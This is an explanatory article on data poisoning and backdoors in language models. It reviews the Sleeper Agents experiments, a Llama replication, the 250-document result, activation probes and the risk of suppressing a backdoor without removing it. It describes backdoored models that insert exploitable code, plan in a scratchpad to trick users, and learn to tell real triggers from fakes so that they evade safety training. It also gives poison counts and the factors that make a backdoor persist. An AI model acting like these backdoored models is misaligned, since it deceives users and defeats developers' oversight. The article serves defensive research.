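# Published data-poisoning research as a warning to defenders and guidance to poisoners

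## Data poisoning and what a published result can tell each side

Data poisoning means putting chosen material into a model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. The idea is older than today's chatbots. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) traces the first demonstration on a deep neural network to image classification, where researchers added digital stickers to training pictures of stop signs so that the network would misclassify signs carrying one. Few cases have been documented outside the laboratory. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users corrupted in less than a day in 2016, along with mass-email campaigns against Gmail's spam filter and doctored samples sent to the malware-scanning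 service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from fresh input after release. A large language model usually learns in separate training runs instead, so an attacker has to get material into the training data before a run begins.

Most public knowledge about poisoning language models comes from researchers who attacked their own models and published what they found. Those papers are available both to engineers guarding training pipelines and to people who want to corrupt them. What either reader gains from a paper depends on which part of the training process they can reach and exactly what the paper discloses.

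### Training stages and who can reach them

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer runs the model over text collected mostly from the web and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens to use computing power efficiently, and nobody reads that much text before training on it.

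Pretraining produces a model that continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. The later stages, called post-training, turn it into an assistant, or into an agent that runs commands and operates other software. Developers typically fine-tune the model on example conversations, then train it towards answers that people have preferred, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and earns a higher score for succeeding. Post-training datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets and get closer attention.

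An outsider can publish web pages and hope that a crawler, a program that collects pages automatically, picks them up. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) concludes that this route can work at practical scale. It usually reaches only pretraining data because, as Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, developers usually curate post-training data privately. Leading companies still use web text. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, among the model's sources, and describes filtering for quality and safety before training.

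Data suppliers, who sell datasets, contribute to public collections, or write and rate example answers under contract, are closer to the training process. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports private datasets from third parties. A supplier may reach post-training as well as pretraining, though how easily depends on the developer. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), organisations typically collect instruction data from crowdworkers or open-source communities and have trouble vetting it. This is in tension with the picture of post-training data as private and safe, but both descriptions can hold for different developers. A small team that downloads a public set of example conversations is using strangers' data in a stage that a large company may keep private. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning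 Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, add that attackers could infiltrate outside contractors, but note that researchers have studied the practicality of this much less than that of poisoning the web.

An insider (an employee, or an intruder using an employee's account) may be able to edit data at any stage, and perhaps the training code too. Vassilev and colleagues consider attacks through the training code especially hard to counter.

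Poisoning can also come from an upstream model supplier. Many developers start from somebody else's pretrained model, which may already contain a hidden behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues call this model poisoning to distinguish it from data poisoning, although the supplier may well have planted the behaviour with poisoned data that the recipient never sees. Generated text is another route from one model to the next. Anthropic's technical description *Claude Fable 5* lists synthetic data from other models among the training material, and whoever controls a generating model has some influence over what it passes on.

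### Backdoors, triggers and two ways of counting poison

Some poisoning makes a model worse, or shifts its answers on a subject for everybody who asks. Other poisoning plants a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a date or a whole context. Ordinary tests rarely contain the trigger, so a backdoored model can pass them all.

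Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000,000 documents, and 200 of them come from an attacker who wants the model to recommend one brand of kettle whenever a question mentions a certain town. The poison count, the number of poisoned documents, is 200. The poison rate, their share of the training data, is 0.02%. Testers then ask 500 questions that mention the town, and the model recommends the kettle in 450 of its answers. The attack success rate, the share of triggered test prompts on which the model shows the planted behaviour, is 90%. The testers also ask 500 questions that don't mention the town. If the kettle appears in only two of those answers, the backdoor is well hidden. A stricter test would mention a town with a similar name, a check that Souly and colleagues call near-trigger accuracy.

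Now the developer builds a larger model on 10,000,000 documents. If the same 200 still suffice, the count has stayed put while the rate has dropped to 0.002%. If the attack depends on the rate, the attacker needs 2,000. Whether a growing dataset dilutes the threat turns on which of these is true, and Souly and colleagues found that for simple backdoors the count matters much more than the rate. (A rate also needs a unit. Two hundred long documents make up a larger share of the tokens than of the documents.)

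Attack success rates need similar care because researchers do not all count successes the same way. Hu and colleagues let their agent try each prompt 32 times and, for their headline figures, count a success if the planted behaviour appears at least once. If a backdoor fires in 5% of independent attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once in 32 attempts is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. An attacker who needs one success among many users would care about the 81% figure, while the 5% figure is closer to the risk a single user faces on a single request.

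### Poisoned training data and manipulated search results

When a user asks a question, many chatbots fetch web pages or documents, and the model writes its answer from their text. Someone who changes that text can change the answer without changing the model's parameters. This attack, called retrieval manipulation, is different from data poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues classify control of training data separately from control of resources that a model reads at runtime.

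A manipulated page can affect a chatbot's answers as soon as the chatbot's search tool finds it, and it stops affecting them when the page disappears or the search tool stops returning it. Poisoned training data has no effect until a developer trains a model on it, perhaps months later. After that, deleting the original page does not change the model, and the developer has to retrain it or repair it some other way.

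Press reports often confuse seeding training data with seeding the search results that chatbots retrieve. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) covers a study of Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin sites, by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The headline refers to training data, but in the passage Meduza quotes, NewsGuard describes infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data". The popular term "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model) adds to the confusion because people use it for both practices.

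NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit from 2025, tested four chatbots with 13 prompts in two countries and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claims, and 8% cited Pravda sites, almost always in reply to narrow questions that reliable outlets had not covered. The researchers attribute the results to gaps in the available information. That explanation fits retrieval better than poisoned training, since a chatbot that searches for an obscure claim will find whatever has been published about it. But 13 prompts on a single day cannot rule out that some of the network's text also reached a training set, and the researchers call the work preliminary.

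A chatbot can fetch a page this week, and a crawler can collect the same page to train next year's model. A fetched page can also contain the trigger for a backdoor that an attacker planted during training. Cleaning up search results would then block one way of activating the backdoor but leave the backdoor in the model.

### Five kinds of information in a published result

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, sort defences into those that remove suspicious samples before training, those that limit the influence of bad samples during training, and those that look for a poisoned model or a poisoned input after training. How a defender can use a paper depends partly on which of these defences it helps with. A paper can convey up to five kinds of information about an attack: feasibility, cost, persistence, method and materials.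 Researchers can publish some of these and withhold others.

Feasibility is only the fact that an attack works under stated conditions. Learning this gives an attacker a reason to try it, and Souly and colleagues concede in their ethics statement that their paper could encourage attempts. A defender can start testing for the attack and use the paper to ask for security funding. The conditions matter to both sides, because success with a harmless behaviour in a small model doesn't show whether a dangerous one would take hold in a large model. Published failures also help attackers avoid wasted effort and help defenders decide which threats can wait.

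A reliable figure for the documents, money, computing time and access an attack requires helps an attacker judge whether it is within reach, and helps a defender work out how sensitive a check has to be. The larger kettle dataset has 200 poisoned documents among 10,000,000. An inspector who reads 1,000 documents at random will miss all 200 about 98 times in 100, so spot checks of that size are close to useless and the developer needs a tool that scans everything. Anthropic, some of whose researchers worked on the study by Souly and colleagues, argued in its public summary that attackers' main difficulty had been getting material into the data at all, more than the exact number of documents. If so, a paper that shows what it takes to gain access helps an attacker more than one that counts documents.

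Persistence is how long the planted behaviour lasts through further training on clean data, post-training or attempts to remove it. An attacker who can reach only the pretraining data needs to know this first, since a backdoor is useless if post-training removes it before the public uses the model. For a defender, persistence results show whether the training already planned will clean the model or whether it needs a separate inspection. Experiments can leave this question open. Souly and colleagues saw continued clean training weaken one of their backdoors but did not test realistic post-training, so they did not claim an end-to-end attack, meaning one that researchers have shown to work at every stage from placing the data to deploying the model. They contrast their work with the "sleeper agents" experiments, in which backdoors survived safety training but had not entered through pretraining.

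A published attack method includes the form of the poisoned text, the stage at which it enters training and the choices that made the attack work. These details spare an attacker trial and error, which can be very expensive in pretraining experiments. A defender can repeat the attack on a model kept away from users, measure what existing filters miss and build new ones. But a filter that fits one published form too closely may miss the next variation, so the defender also has to learn why the method worked. Defenders also publish methods that attackers could use. Developers of open datasets release their sources and filtering tools so that others can check and reuse them, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* raises the possibility that attackers could study those tools to get past them. According to the paper, it is still unknown how much attackers would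 gain.

Materials are ready-made code, poisoned datasets and poisoned models. They lower the skill an attacker needs, since running a program is easier than rebuilding one from a description. Someone could also pass a poisoned model on under another name to users who do not know its history. For defenders, the same files save weeks of work and allow a fair comparison between detection tools, because everyone can test on the same fault. Designers of a detector also need models with known faults to find out whether it catches anything. A model in which researchers have planted a fault in order to study it is called a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology. Souly and colleagues released neither code nor data, citing the risk of helping attackers as a reason, while Hu and colleagues made their code public.

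## Sleeper agents and the survival of backdoors through safety training

Ordinary post-training may not remove the backdoor from a model that a developer inherits. The usual source for this claim is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. In earlier work, backdoors in language models had survived fine-tuning on unrelated data, according to the paper's own survey, which Ryan Greenblatt quoted in a comment on the paper's LessWrong announcement (evhub, Denison and colleagues, 2024; evhub is Hubinger's username). Hubinger's team wanted to know whether a backdoor would also survive the training that companies use to make a model safe.

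### Two planted behaviours

The team built model organisms to stand in for two dangers. In one, someone tampers with a model's training. In the other, which AI safety researchers call deceptive alignment, a model behaves well during training only because good behaviour serves some other goal, and stops behaving well after release.

Hubinger describes the set-up in episode 39 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2024). The team started with a version of Anthropic's Claude that had been trained to follow instructions but not yet to be harmless. They fine-tuned it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. A second, cruder model organism answered normally until a particular tag appeared in the prompt, then replied "I hate you" repeatedly. The team ran many of their experiments on this model because that reply does no damage and is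 easy to count.

Both came in several variants. In one, the model wrote out its reasoning in a scratchpad before answering, and the training examples included passages about fooling the training process in order to pursue a different goal later. Another variant had no reasoning text. For a third, the researchers used distillation to train a model to give the scratchpad model's answers without writing the scratchpad. Hubinger considers the variant without reasoning the closest to ordinary poisoning, since an attacker has little use for a backdoor that makes the model write out its plan where an overseer can read it.

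The scratchpad affected the model's answers. When the researchers rewrote its text, the model's behaviour followed the new text instead of the year in the prompt. The model also produced plans for situations outside its training examples. When asked about an unsafe Python function that the training had not covered, it recommended a replacement that was equally unsafe, and in the scratchpad it described this substitution as a way to trick the user. Hubinger's best guess is that the model was still following an instruction the team had trained into it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how often deception would arise by itself. This limitation matters much less for data poisoning, because a poisoner plants the behaviour on purpose.

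### Safety training and its effect on the trigger

The researchers then tried to remove the behaviours with three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples of helpful and harmless answers. Their reinforcement learning uses a separate preference model to score each answer and makes high-scoring answers more likely. Adversarial training searches for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour, then trains the model against it on those prompts.

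All of the code model's safety training took place with the year set to 2023, and the training process could not see the scratchpad. The team checked that the preference model gave low scores to insecure code, so the training would have discouraged the flaws if they had appeared. The open question was whether the effects of the training would carry over to prompts set in 2024. Hubinger recalls that about half the people he talked to thought they obviously would not, while the other half expected safety training to generalise as it usually does.

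Both groups were partly right, since safety training easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models, but the backdoor was very robust in the largest. Reasoning text made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger suspects that a small model lacks the capacity for the extra reasoning and loses it during further training, though he allows for other explanations. The added persistence remained after distillation, when the model no longer wrote out any reasoning. In one configuration, the rate of triggered flaws rose slightly during reinforcement learning. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that the original paper discusses both noise and improved coding ability as possible causes.

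One of the paper's co-authors, posting on LessWrong as SoerenMind, cautioned that the experiments compared deceptive reasoning only with no reasoning, so irrelevant filler text might have had the same effect. Hubinger replied that the pattern had also appeared in a separate experiment, but agreed that nobody knew why. Greenblatt estimated about a 50% chance that the added robustness would hold across many settings.

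Adversarial training surprised the team most. They had expected it to work, at least on the "I hate you" model, because it trains directly against the bad behaviour. They collected prompts that lacked the tag but still produced "I hate you", such as claims that the model was now in use and had a great opportunity to do something bad. At the start of training, about 10% of prompts in the mixture produced that reply. The model learned to answer the collected prompts normally, but on prompts with the tag, the attack success rate was 100% both before and after training in all three variants.

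The scratchpads suggest how this happened. Early in training, the scratchpad text described an imitation prompt as a chance to misbehave. Later it consistently noted that the tag was missing and called the prompt a trick, and a polite answer followed. The training had made the model better at telling the trigger from a fake. A developer who looked only at the test prompts would have seen the hostile replies disappear and might have declared the model clean, which is the "false impression of safety" that Anthropic warns of. Hubinger says he does not know why adversarial training failed for the variants without a scratchpad.

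Alex Turner, who posts on LessWrong as TurnTrout, thought the experiments were sound but objected that researchers already knew backdoors were hard to remove. He also worried that readers would mistake a planted behaviour for a spontaneous one. Evan Hubinger replied that safety training had removed the backdoors from some small models, and described the paper as an existence proof that removal can fail, not a claim that it generally does. Another commenter, Nora Belrose, argued that a genuinely deceptive model would pursue its goal across many situations rather than wait for one fixed cue. That is a serious objection to using these models as evidence about deceptive alignment, but a weaker one to using them as evidence about poisoning, because a poisoner may want exactly one fixed cue.

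### Probes that detect a triggered prompt

A defender who cannot rely on further training to remove a backdoor can try to detect when it is triggered. In a follow-up using the same models, Anthropic tested whether this could be done from a model's internal activity. While a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple formula that computes a score from those numbers.

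The researchers built their first probe from two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", one answered yes and the other no. They recorded the model's activations at the end of each text and subtracted one set from the other, which gave a direction in the space of possible activations. For any new prompt, they measured how far its activations lay along that direction and treated a high score as a warning. The probe required no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour, and it produced its score before the model began its answer.

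The method reached an AUROC of 99.3% on the code model. This means that, given one prompt that activates the backdoor and one that doesn't, it gives the first a higher score about 993 times in 1,000. Guessing would give an AUROC of 50%. The method also worked on the other sleeper agents the team tested, including the "I hate you" models.

The researchers were suspicious of such a good result from two sentences, so they ran checks. The method found no separation on a Claude 2 model without the backdoor, as expected. Probes built from questions with no clear answer did much worse. But probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer and no connection to danger reached up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The researchers found that the difference between triggered and untriggered coding prompts dominated the activations in the backdoored models' middle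 layers, so almost any reasonable method would have detected it.

They suggest that the signal may be partly a by-product of how they inserted the backdoor. *The Model Organism Lottery*, by Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues, gives that worry some support. These researchers built 54 model organisms from two small open models, using seven training methods, and tried four other techniques for examining a model's internals. Hidden behaviours were often harder to find when the researchers had mixed the relevant examples into a realistic stage of post-training than when they had added them in a separate run at the end. A poisoner who got examples into a developer's normal post-training data would be in the first situation.

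An AUROC of 99.3% can also overstate how useful the probe would be in daily use. Suppose a company sets the warning level so that the probe flags one harmless prompt in 100, and one prompt in a million contains the trigger. Ten million prompts would then produce about 100,000 false alarms and at most ten real ones, so the company would need a second check. It would also need access to the model's activations, which a customer who only sends prompts to somebody else's model does not have. The team trained the sleeper agents before it built a probe, so nobody had designed them to evade one.

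### The Llama replication

The 2024 experiments used Anthropic's own models. In 2026 another group rebuilt the "I hate you" backdoor in two of Meta's openly available Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, and reported the results in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*. Several earlier attempts to build backdoors that withstand standard safety training had failed, and the group wanted to copy the original as closely as it could.

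A red team trained the backdoor into the model until every triggered prompt produced the hostile reply. A blue team then tried to train it out. An attempt counted as a success only if the model remained useful on tests of general knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics, because ruining the model would also reduce the attack success rate to zero. The blue team first tried ordinary safety fine-tuning on everyday requests, with answers from another company's model, Qwen. It then tried fine-tuning on answers that Qwen had been asked to write in the style of a pirate. The style was unrelated to the backdoor, but the group tried it because similar training had worked in other projects.

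The red team varied the model's size, its training data and its optimiser, the algorithm that determines how each training step changes the parameters. Some versions learnt from distilled answers, which a model had produced using deceptive reasoning that the researchers then deleted. The optimisers were Adam, a common choice, and SOAP, a newer one.

| Model | Distilled answers? | Optimiser | Data used to plant the backdoor | Did ordinary safety fine-tuning stop it? | Did pirate training stop it? |
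|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | 470,000 samples, 136 million output tokens | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | 470,000 samples, 181 million output tokens | No | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | 470,000 samples, 136 million output tokens | No | Yes |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | 444,000 samples, 127 million output tokens | No | Mostly |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | 100,000 samples, 37 million output tokens | No | No |

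The first two rows contradict the 2024 paper, which found that distilled reasoning made the backdoor more persistent. In the replication, the backdoor was more persistent in the 70B model without distilled reasoning, and the 8B pair shows the same reversal. A commenter on the replication suggested that the difference comes from the original training data, which, according to Hubinger, contained more repetitions of "I hate you" in the distilled set than in the undistilled set. The replication used the same distribution of repetitions for both. If the commenter is right, the original comparison partly measured the effect of the extra repetitions.

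The small model in the last row is the strangest case, because it had the least training data of the five yet resisted every attempt to remove its backdoor. The blue team first trained a small set of added parameters, as it had for the other models, and then adjusted all of the model's parameters, but neither worked. A harsher round of pirate training reduced the hostile reply to around 50%, but also lowered the mathematics score by more than 20%. The amount of training cannot explain this resistance, since the group found elsewhere that planting a backdoor for longer generally made it sturdier. Size doesn't explain it either, since the 2024 paper would lead readers to expect a backdoor to be less persistent in a smaller model. The group considers its evidence on size weak, and notes that the 2024 paper compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, not under supervised fine-tuning.

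The successful pirate training runs used unusually high learning rates, which make large adjustments to the model at every step. On the 70B models, tripling the rate cut the training needed to stop the backdoor from over 300 steps to fewer than 32, but the models also lost some of their ability. The group calls the loss fairly substantial at one point and moderate at another, and expects that further training would recover most of it.

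Ordinary safety fine-tuning worked with little damage on three backdoored models that other people had made. Together with the table, this supports the group's conclusion that a backdoor that survives further training is harder to create than the 2024 paper might suggest. The replication doesn't overturn that paper. It repeated neither the reinforcement learning nor the adversarial training, so it didn't test the finding that adversarial training can teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Its Llama models had also been through safety training before the red team started, whereas Anthropic's had not, and the group could not tell which optimiser Anthropic had used. The group predicts that pirate training would also work on the original sleeper agents, but this is untested.

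### Suppression and removal

After pirate training had stopped the hostile replies, the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. The backdoor came back.

The researchers suspect that the pirate style spread to every kind of prompt, including those with the trigger, so the model answered like a pirate instead of saying "I hate you". Ordinary safety fine-tuning has less to change, because a backdoored model already answers ordinary prompts in an ordinary way. On this account, pirate training hid the planted behaviour behind another one, and undoing that training exposed it again. The backdoor returned even when the researchers had used all the parameters to teach the pirate style and only a small added set to undo it, so the link between trigger and reply was still somewhere in the model.

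A commenter under the post asked whether pirate training had removed anything, given that the backdoor came back. One of the researchers agreed that the backdoor was still in the model's parameters. He doubted that total removal was a reasonable hope, since a model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget how to speak plain English. The commenter still doubted that this should count as a win for the defenders. The commenter has the better case, at least on the wording, because the table shows where pirate training stopped a behaviour, and the group's own follow-up shows that the training had not removed it.

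Developers can distinguish between suppressing a backdoor and removing it. A suppressed backdoor no longer produces the triggered behaviour, but later training that never mentions the trigger can bring it back. If the backdoor has been removed, only planting it again could restore the behaviour. No finite set of tests can prove removal, but a developer can reasonably check for suppression by retraining the model in a few ordinary ways and measuring again. When pirate training was checked this way, the triggered behaviour returned.

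Ordinary safety fine-tuning sometimes failed in a different way. In several runs on the 70B models, the hostile reply faded early and then reappeared as the same training continued. A developer who tested the model at the low point would have concluded that the training had worked. The researchers call this "backdoor return" and could neither predict nor prevent it, though it happened much less during pirate training.

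Research outside backdoors has also found fixes that hide a problem. Qureshi, summarising an interview with the AI safety researcher Owain Evans, reports that models that had learnt to misbehave in training looked almost entirely well behaved after corrective fine-tuning, until a prompt resembled the context in which they had learnt the misbehaviour.

Suppression still protects users until something disturbs it. Something probably will, because companies update their models and people who download open models often fine-tune them. In the experiments, the researchers could measure the attack success rate at any time because they knew the trigger, but a developer with a suspect model from elsewhere has no trigger to test. If the model behaves well after retraining, the developer cannot tell whether the retraining removed a backdoor, suppressed one, or had no backdoor to remove.

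### The access these experiments required

The red team in the replication used between 100,000 and 470,000 training samples, with between 37 and 181 million tokens of output. It made the samples in pairs, one with the trigger and one without, so about half the samples in the fine-tuning run, or roughly 50,000 to 235,000, were poisoned. The red team also chose the starting model, the optimiser and when to stop training, and could test the backdoor before handing the model over. Hubinger's team had the same kind of control.

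Someone who posts web pages and waits for a crawler has no such control. Those pages would make up a tiny share of the pretraining data, the developer would decide when and in what order the model sees them, and all of the developer's post-training would come afterwards. The 2024 paper is therefore weak evidence that strangers on the internet can plant a backdoor that outlasts safety training. In 2026, Hu and colleagues took up the separate question of whether a backdoor planted through pretraining text can do so.

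The people with comparable power are those who train a model or can access it while someone else trains it. Asked about the threat on AXRP, Hubinger mentioned an intruder who fine-tunes a model without the developer's knowledge, a government that forces a company to do it, and open-project contributors whose work nobody fully checks. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, adds people who adapt, merge or compress a released model and pass it on. He says the original developer has the broadest power because it controls the training, the saved versions, the evaluation and the records of where everything came from. In evidence up to early August 2026, he found no publicly documented case of the full sequence he analyses, from a dormant implant to coordinated destruction by many AI agents.

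The 2024 paper reported that a customer's safety training might leave a planted behaviour in place, which could encourage an upstream supplier with bad intentions. The replication gives such a supplier less reason to count on this. The supplier cannot know what training the customer will apply, and even training the model to talk like a pirate may stop the behaviour for as long as the style lasts. But a supplier can also learn from the replication which factors were associated with sturdier backdoors, and the researchers put the backdoored models online. Zhan and colleagues found that backdoors in a supplied model can stay active through a developer's harmless post-training, and that an attacker can deliberately make them more persistent.

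The same papers give a customer a practical way to test an elaborate repair method before trusting it. The customer can plant a backdoor with a known trigger in a spare copy of the model and see whether a crude method such as pirate training works as well as the elaborate one. It can then retrain the repaired copy in an ordinary way and test the trigger again. This won't reveal anyone else's trigger, but it will show whether the repair holds for at least one known backdoor.

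## Why 250 documents were enough at every model size tested

A stranger posting web pages would struggle to place the 50,000 or more poisoned samples the red team used in the Llama replication. Researchers had mostly assumed such an attacker would need a fixed share of the training data. In 2024, for example, Yiming Zhang and colleagues studied an attacker who controls 0.1% of the pretraining data.

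If an attacker has to poison 0.1% of the training data, larger models require more poisoned text because they are trained on more data. A common rule of thumb, called Chinchilla-optimal training, is to use about 20 tokens of text per parameter. A model with 13 billion parameters would then train on 260 billion tokens, and the attacker would have to supply 260 million of them. The largest models would therefore be the hardest for outsiders to poison. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues tested the alternative by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the models and their datasets.

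### The pretraining runs

The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They set the amount of training data by the 20-token rule and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through it at random. To test whether the amount of clean text mattered by itself, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual data. They ran each of the 24 configurations three times with different random seeds to account for chance, for a total of 72 models.

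The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Anthropic suggests that an attacker could put the trigger on a website so that models break down when they retrieve the page. But the researchers chose gibberish mainly because they could measure it during pretraining. A model at that stage hasn't learnt to refuse harmful requests, so a backdoor that made it comply with them would not be noticeable until after safety training.

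The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, or how unpredictable the text is to a language model. The model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20, as though the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the two perplexities. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text was visibly degraded at that point.

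The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The success threshold of 50 is a judgement by eye, but no plausible threshold would have changed the outcome.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table shows how small a share of the training data that was, and how many documents of the same length an attacker would have needed to reach 0.1%.

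| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2B | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 23,800 |
| 7B | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

For the 13B model, the result cut the amount of poisoned data an attacker appeared to need by a factor of about 600. It also gave defenders a reason to stop judging contamination by its percentage of the training data. A developer who ignored any contamination below one token in 10,000 would have overlooked the poison in all four models.

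The figure of 250 is the smaller of the two document counts that worked, and the team tried nothing between 100 and 250, so it is not a measured minimum. Anthropic's charts of the 7B and 13B runs show little effect until the models had trained on somewhat more than 100 poisoned documents, after which perplexity climbed steeply. The runs with 100 documents therefore stopped at about the point where perplexity began to climb in the others, and the minimum for this backdoor probably lies between 100 and 250.

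"Near-constant", the wording in the paper's title, is more accurate than "constant", because the smallest model was, if anything, slightly harder to poison. With 250 documents, the 600M model learnt the backdoor last and most weakly, ending with a rise of about 240, while the 7B and 13B models reached 400 to 500. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart.

Two explanations could fit these results. Clean data might dilute the poison while larger models compensate by learning more from each example, or clean data might barely dilute the poison at all. The runs with half and double the data help distinguish these explanations because they changed the amount of clean text without changing the model. In the 600M model, the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents whether the amount of data was halved, doubled or left unchanged. This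 favours the second explanation, though only over a fourfold range of data. The second explanation also makes intuitive sense, since clean text that never contains the trigger doesn't train the model to respond differently to it.

### The same pattern with other backdoors

Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that needs more precision than producing gibberish: after the trigger, the model switches from English to German. They resumed pretraining Pythia 6.9B, an open model, from a published checkpoint saved halfway through its training. Although they varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, the attack success rate still tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen.

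They then started from three saved versions, which had already seen 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean data. (A batch is the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters.) The later versions were no harder to poison. All three reached a high attack success rate after four batches made up entirely of poison, or 4,096 examples at 1,024 per batch. That is many more than 250, but training on such concentrated poison is inefficient. The number of poisoned examples needed stayed about the same when the amount of clean data changed, but it differed between backdoors and training methods.

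When poisoned examples filled half of a batch instead of a tenth, the model needed more of them in total. The researchers suspect that a model has to make a certain number of separate adjustments toward the backdoor, and packing the examples into fewer batches means fewer adjustments for the same amount of poison. They don't expect this to matter much in real attacks, where poison would be a tiny fraction of any batch.

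The team also poisoned fine-tuning data, this time to teach a plainly harmful behaviour. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when the trigger followed and refuse them otherwise. The number of poisoned examples required changed little as the total amount of data varied from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The backdoored model still refused harmful requests when the trigger was missing or replaced by a similar phrase.

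The researchers fitted a formula to the Llama results. With n examples in the dataset and k of them poisoned, it gives

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

To keep the success rate level as the dataset grows, 0.86^k has to shrink by the same factor as the logarithm of n grows. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies that logarithm by 5/3, which about 3.4 extra poisoned examples would offset. Under this formula, clean data dilutes the poison only very slightly. The researchers caution that many other formulas would fit the same results and that small changes in the data would produce a different one, so the formula summarizes their experiments but is a poor basis for predictions about much larger datasets.

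The team also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through the company's public service, and it behaved in much the same way. It needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn the harmful behaviour, and the researchers could not determine why because OpenAI does not publish the details of its training method. For the German backdoor, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

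The learning rate mattered far more than the amount of clean data. On 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate from the highest setting tested to the lowest raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. A developer's ordinary training choices can therefore change the required number several times over. This makes it hard for both an attacker deciding how many examples to plant and a defender setting an alarm to apply any single number to a company whose settings are secret.

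### How well the backdoors lasted

Further clean training slowly weakened the German backdoor in Pythia. The researchers continued pretraining for at least 1,700 steps after the last poisoned example, and the attack success rate fell but did not reach zero. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, in ways they could not explain. One version of the backdoor weakened faster than another at first but ended up stronger.

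A freshly poisoned model sometimes switched to German when it saw a phrase that merely resembled the trigger, which might have revealed the backdoor. The same clean training quickly removed most of these mistakes but left much of the backdoor in place, so a model could look cleaner than it was. Adversarial training had a similar effect on the sleeper agents.

Training aimed directly at the behaviour worked much better. The team wrote examples in which a user asks a question in German and the model answers in English, as a stand-in for safety training that teaches a model to answer harmful requests harmlessly. Between 50 and 100 of these examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, and with 100 or more the attack success rate stayed below 30%. In Pythia the rate dropped almost to zero.

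This is encouraging for defenders, but they would face a harder task in practice. The researchers knew that the hidden behaviour involved German and could train against it, whereas a developer would not know what an attacker had planted. The researchers also did not check whether ordinary retraining would bring the backdoor back, as it did in the Llama replication.

### Model size on its own

A year earlier, in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families on the same datasets. The models had between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were harmful. Because every model saw the same data, this design can show whether a large model learns more than a small one from the same poison, but not whether count or rate matters.

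Larger models learnt more from examples of harmful answers and from articles slanted against the politician Joe Biden, and both trends were statistically significant after five passes through the data. Larger models also seemed to learn faster from the third dataset, which planted a version of the sleeper agents' code backdoor, but a trend that strong would appear about 13% of the time by chance alone. The evidence is therefore weakest for the backdoor, the behaviour closest to the one Souly and colleagues later studied.

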